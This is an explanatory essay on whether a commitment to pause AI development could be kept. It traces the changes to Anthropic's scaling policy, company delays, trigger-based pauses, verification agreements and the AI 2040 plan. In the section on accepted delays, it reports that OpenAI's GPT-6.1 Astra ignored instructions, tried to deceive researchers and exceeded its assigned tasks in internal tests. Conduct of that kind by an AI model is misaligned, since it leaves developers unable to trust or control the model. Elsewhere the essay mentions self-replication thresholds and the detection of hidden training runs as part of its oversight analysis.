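Dickens thinks pausing at human-level AI would be harder than pausing now. AI that could do most jobs would be worth so much that the industry would lobby hard against any halt. Enforcement would also be harder. If one person in a garage with the latest model could do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would have far more people to watch. And cheap artificial workers might already have changed society so much that a plan made years earlier would no longer fit.

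Dickens also considers a cautious developer that plans to race ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. When the time comes, pausing would certainly cost it profits, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, whereas the catastrophe that continuing might cause would be uncertain. Dickens doubts that anyone could judge that risk fairly under so much pressure to conclude that it is small.

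Dickens counters that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it far more if it takes people's jobs. Unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the financial incentives against pausing. Dickens hopes it does, but doesn't think this possibility is a reason to wait.

In a 2023 debate on much the same question, the anonymous lab researcher who favoured conditional pauses expected the will to pause to grow as the evidence of danger became clearer, so a later pause would also be longer. A commenter replied that the length depends on how the losses from each day of pausing compare with the risk it removes, and that both would rise. Making AI systems five times larger might automate another 1 to 7% of a country's economy, and then even a month's delay would look like a huge loss. The commenter also expected races to keep getting worse, which would make a long pause easier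 to get early on than later.

The researcher still guessed that clearer risks would matter more, because governments care more about avoiding danger than about lost growth, as the COVID-19 lockdowns showed. The researcher worried more that governments would come to see powerful AI as essential to national security.

Since then, the pressure to stop and the money at stake have grown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A voter backlash against AI and data centres helped define the November midterm elections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), though voters who object to a data centre don't necessarily want to halt AI research. In the same month, Anthropic raised $81 billion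 in the largest initial public offering on record.

The researcher's worry about national security has also held up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that one reason not to stop was the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, comes closest to testing whether a promise to pause would be kept. The original version required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

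The table shows the promise as it appears in each version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, based on the policy texts and the changelog in the July 2026 edition.

| Version | Date | Commitment on pausing | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | An early trigger for stricter safeguards becomes a prompt for more testing |
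| 2.1 | March 2025 | Same | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Same | Security rules cover fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Stricter safety standards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Same, but Anthropic notes that it may pause in other cases | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
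| 3.2 | April 2026 | Same | An oversight trust can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Same | Revised threshold for biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same | Revised threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic's promise was still unconditional in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

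Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, 29 months after first making it. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explained that the overall risk depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but it gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it might do harm.

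Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had said that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross one of the policy's thresholds for automated AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. The company therefore rewrote the policy as the threshold was getting close, though this doesn't show that it did so to avoid a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with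 such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is when the commitment problem is worst. Anthropic still has to explain why if it goes ahead then. Its board and the oversight trust must both approve the risk report when the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

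In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases. The version also changes how the company decides whether a model is highly capable. If overall progress is steady or slowing, Anthropic won't treat the threshold as crossed, even if AI tools are making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The new definition may well be better, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed it to fix a flaw or to weaken its commitment.

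Critics disagreed about how bad the February change was. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", since Anthropic could have made the policy conditional from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly than silently later.

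Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the original promise. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company only has to publish the new version and record what changed. A company that abandons such a promise keeps its revenue and competitive position, and mainly loses credibility. The policy therefore usefully makes a broken promise visible, but it doesn't ensure that the company will keep its promise.

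### Delays that companies have accepted

Companies sometimes hold models back. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Relaying a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

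OpenAI's cancelled release is good evidence that a leading company will cancel a launch when a model does badly on alignment tests, even when it expects the model to be a major improvement. It is weak evidence that a company would pause development, since OpenAI had a later model on the market within about two months and its development work can't have stopped for long. OpenAI also set the standard and judged for itself whether the next model met it.

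Commercial and safety interests were also at least partly aligned, because customers don't want a model that deceives them and ignores instructions. A harder test would be a model that pleases its users and makes a lot of money while its developers suspect it is dangerous.

Anthropic's delay in November went further because it applied to training. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Johnson also quotes Amodei on two separate delays, one to the general release of new models and one to the full use of a model inside the company.

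*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and has already moved dozens. The 2025 headcount listed only 40 technical safety staff at the company. Some of the new work is security rather than alignment, but a pause that moved this many staff would add research that the running example leaves out.

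A reader of Dickens's post had asked how going public would affect the difficulty of pausing. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% that day. So a listed company can delay a model without investors punishing it, at least when the delay is short. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, though, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating that weekend.

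Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A one-year pause would be almost nine times as long and would use up a company's whole lead. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested the company wouldn't stand by while competitors passed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far accepted delays that were unlikely to make them fall behind competitors, and a late pause would require a much larger sacrifice.

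### Pauses with a trigger set in advance

Deciding beforehand what will trigger a pause can make the promise harder to escape. In 2023, the anonymous lab researcher proposed a conditional pause, in which regulators would require developers to stop improving a model once it reached a set level of risk on standard tests, with some margin for error. Development could resume when the developer showed that the risk wouldn't materialise. One possible trigger was a model that could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability.

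The researcher thought a promise to pause later would win much wider support than an immediate halt. Most people can agree not to build a very dangerous AI system, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. That makes the law easier to pass. But the companies that agreed because the trigger seemed far away will have more reason to fight the law as their models approach that trigger.

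Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to choose a trigger early. The original version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt on their own, much like the researcher's example. In version 2.0 this became a checkpoint for further testing, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for the next level of safeguards. Perhaps the company was right, and a law that froze the first threshold would have stopped AI for a poor reason. But a company that is free to change a trigger whenever it learns something can also change one that has become inconvenient. Someone else, such as a regulator that doesn't profit from the model, could hold that power instead.

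Amodei now proposes legislation that could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. New legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

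A law of this kind would solve much of the commitment problem within one country. Companies would have to stop unless the regulator or the legislature let them continue, so delay or political deadlock would keep the pause in place. An American company that secretly carried on could gain a few months on its rivals but would risk legal penalties. Foreign developers, however, could gain the same few months legally, and every month of the pause would give American companies a stronger argument for repeal.

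Amodei also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Over five generations of models, that could add 10 to 15 months of delay, without anyone having to recognise the threshold or make one very expensive decision. The real delay would be shorter, since companies could keep working with their older models while they waited. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would add at most 70 days over five generations.

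In the 2023 debate, one participant responded to the conditional pause proposal by pointing out that political deals take years. Even narrow nuclear treaties between two countries take years to get started and then another three or four to negotiate. If governments wait for the trigger before they start work on a deal, the pause will probably come too late.

### Checking that others have stopped

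In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown needs several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. The company warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Developers would have much more reason to cheat near the danger point than they do now, because a cheater could then gain the most powerful technology of its time.

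*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes how countries could do the checking. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. That supports Dickens's point about enforcement, and it means that a system built now for use in five years would need regular upgrades.

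Member governments would have to enforce the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Good verification would make a promise to pause easier to keep by removing one excuse for continuing, the fear that a rival hasn't stopped, but a government could still openly leave the agreement.

So far, the United States has mostly relied on voluntary steps. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. On December 3, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

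These deadlines don't require anyone to pause. The White House can put political pressure on a company that misses them, but the commitments are voluntary, and a company that ignored them would avoid some expense and scrutiny. The accord could help a late pause mainly by letting auditors become familiar with the companies before anyone needs to stop. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with that much access would have a fair chance of noticing a training run that continued after it was supposed to end.

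### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't act. In the recommended version, Plan A, the United States and China together delay it until 2040.

In the scenario, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 American election, and countries reach an agreement in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they keep AI no more capable than top human experts. They then formally pause until 2040 to work on alignment and safety. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, told Axios (*First look*) that development would take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

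Most of this delay therefore comes late. Countries sign only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, then spend ten years with already very capable AI. Safety researchers would have powerful systems to study, and the field would be much larger than it is today. The slower pace also makes mistakes in timing less harmful. If AI advances at a tenth of its normal speed, stopping three months late allows only about nine days of normal progress.

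Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that a delay would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as replacing a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that time alone matters less than how much relevant safety work gets done and how large a "safety tax" (another name for the alignment tax) developers can bear. A developer in a close race can't bear much, so a deal that ends the race could help even if it added no time.

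Plan A depends on countries seeing almost everything AI developers do. Companies would publish everything except their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the basic rule that countries let each other see all their AI research and discuss banning anything they don't like. This lets them adjust the rules as they learn, so they don't have to choose the right trigger in 2029.

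The plan also reduces the temptation to leave the deal, because AI stays very useful throughout. Kokotajlo argues that economic output could double every year even during this slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, a government that stayed in the deal would give up some growth but still get much richer.

However, the potential gain from defecting grows every year. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and companies would publish new algorithms that a consortium might ban. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country leaving the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost at once and run them on far more chips than exist today. More countries and companies would be able to do this as the 2030s went on.

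If the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than if nobody had signed it. Forethought, which published that critique, thinks how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. A faster race can't raise the risk of extinction much if it is already 99%, but a failed deal could raise it dramatically if it is 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent very rapid progress.

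The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", measures set up in advance so that a country that breaks the deal can expect to lose its AI chips. The United States and China would enforce it on each other, much as nuclear powers deter each other. If the threat is credible, a country would gain little by defecting and would stand to lose its chips just when defecting would otherwise be most tempting. Of all these arrangements, this comes closest to solving the commitment problem. But the two rival governments would first have to agree to it, and the plan's authors told Axios that they know how unfavourable the politics are.

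One reader preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, and thought this might buy 15 to 30 years on its own. It would also leave fewer chips for a defector to use. Another worried that researchers might discover a way to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which chip controls might not stop. Plan A includes significant limits on algorithmic progress, but this reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing such ideas at all. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if there was the political will, but thought restricting speech could make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

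Deterrence also works only on things countries can count, such as chips and training runs. One critic of the plan noted that officials would still have to decide how to interpret ambiguous evidence about a model's safety, and that in the plan's own failure scenarios they keep explaining the warnings away. A country could keep every promise about its chips and still end the pause too early because its leaders had persuaded themselves the system was safe.
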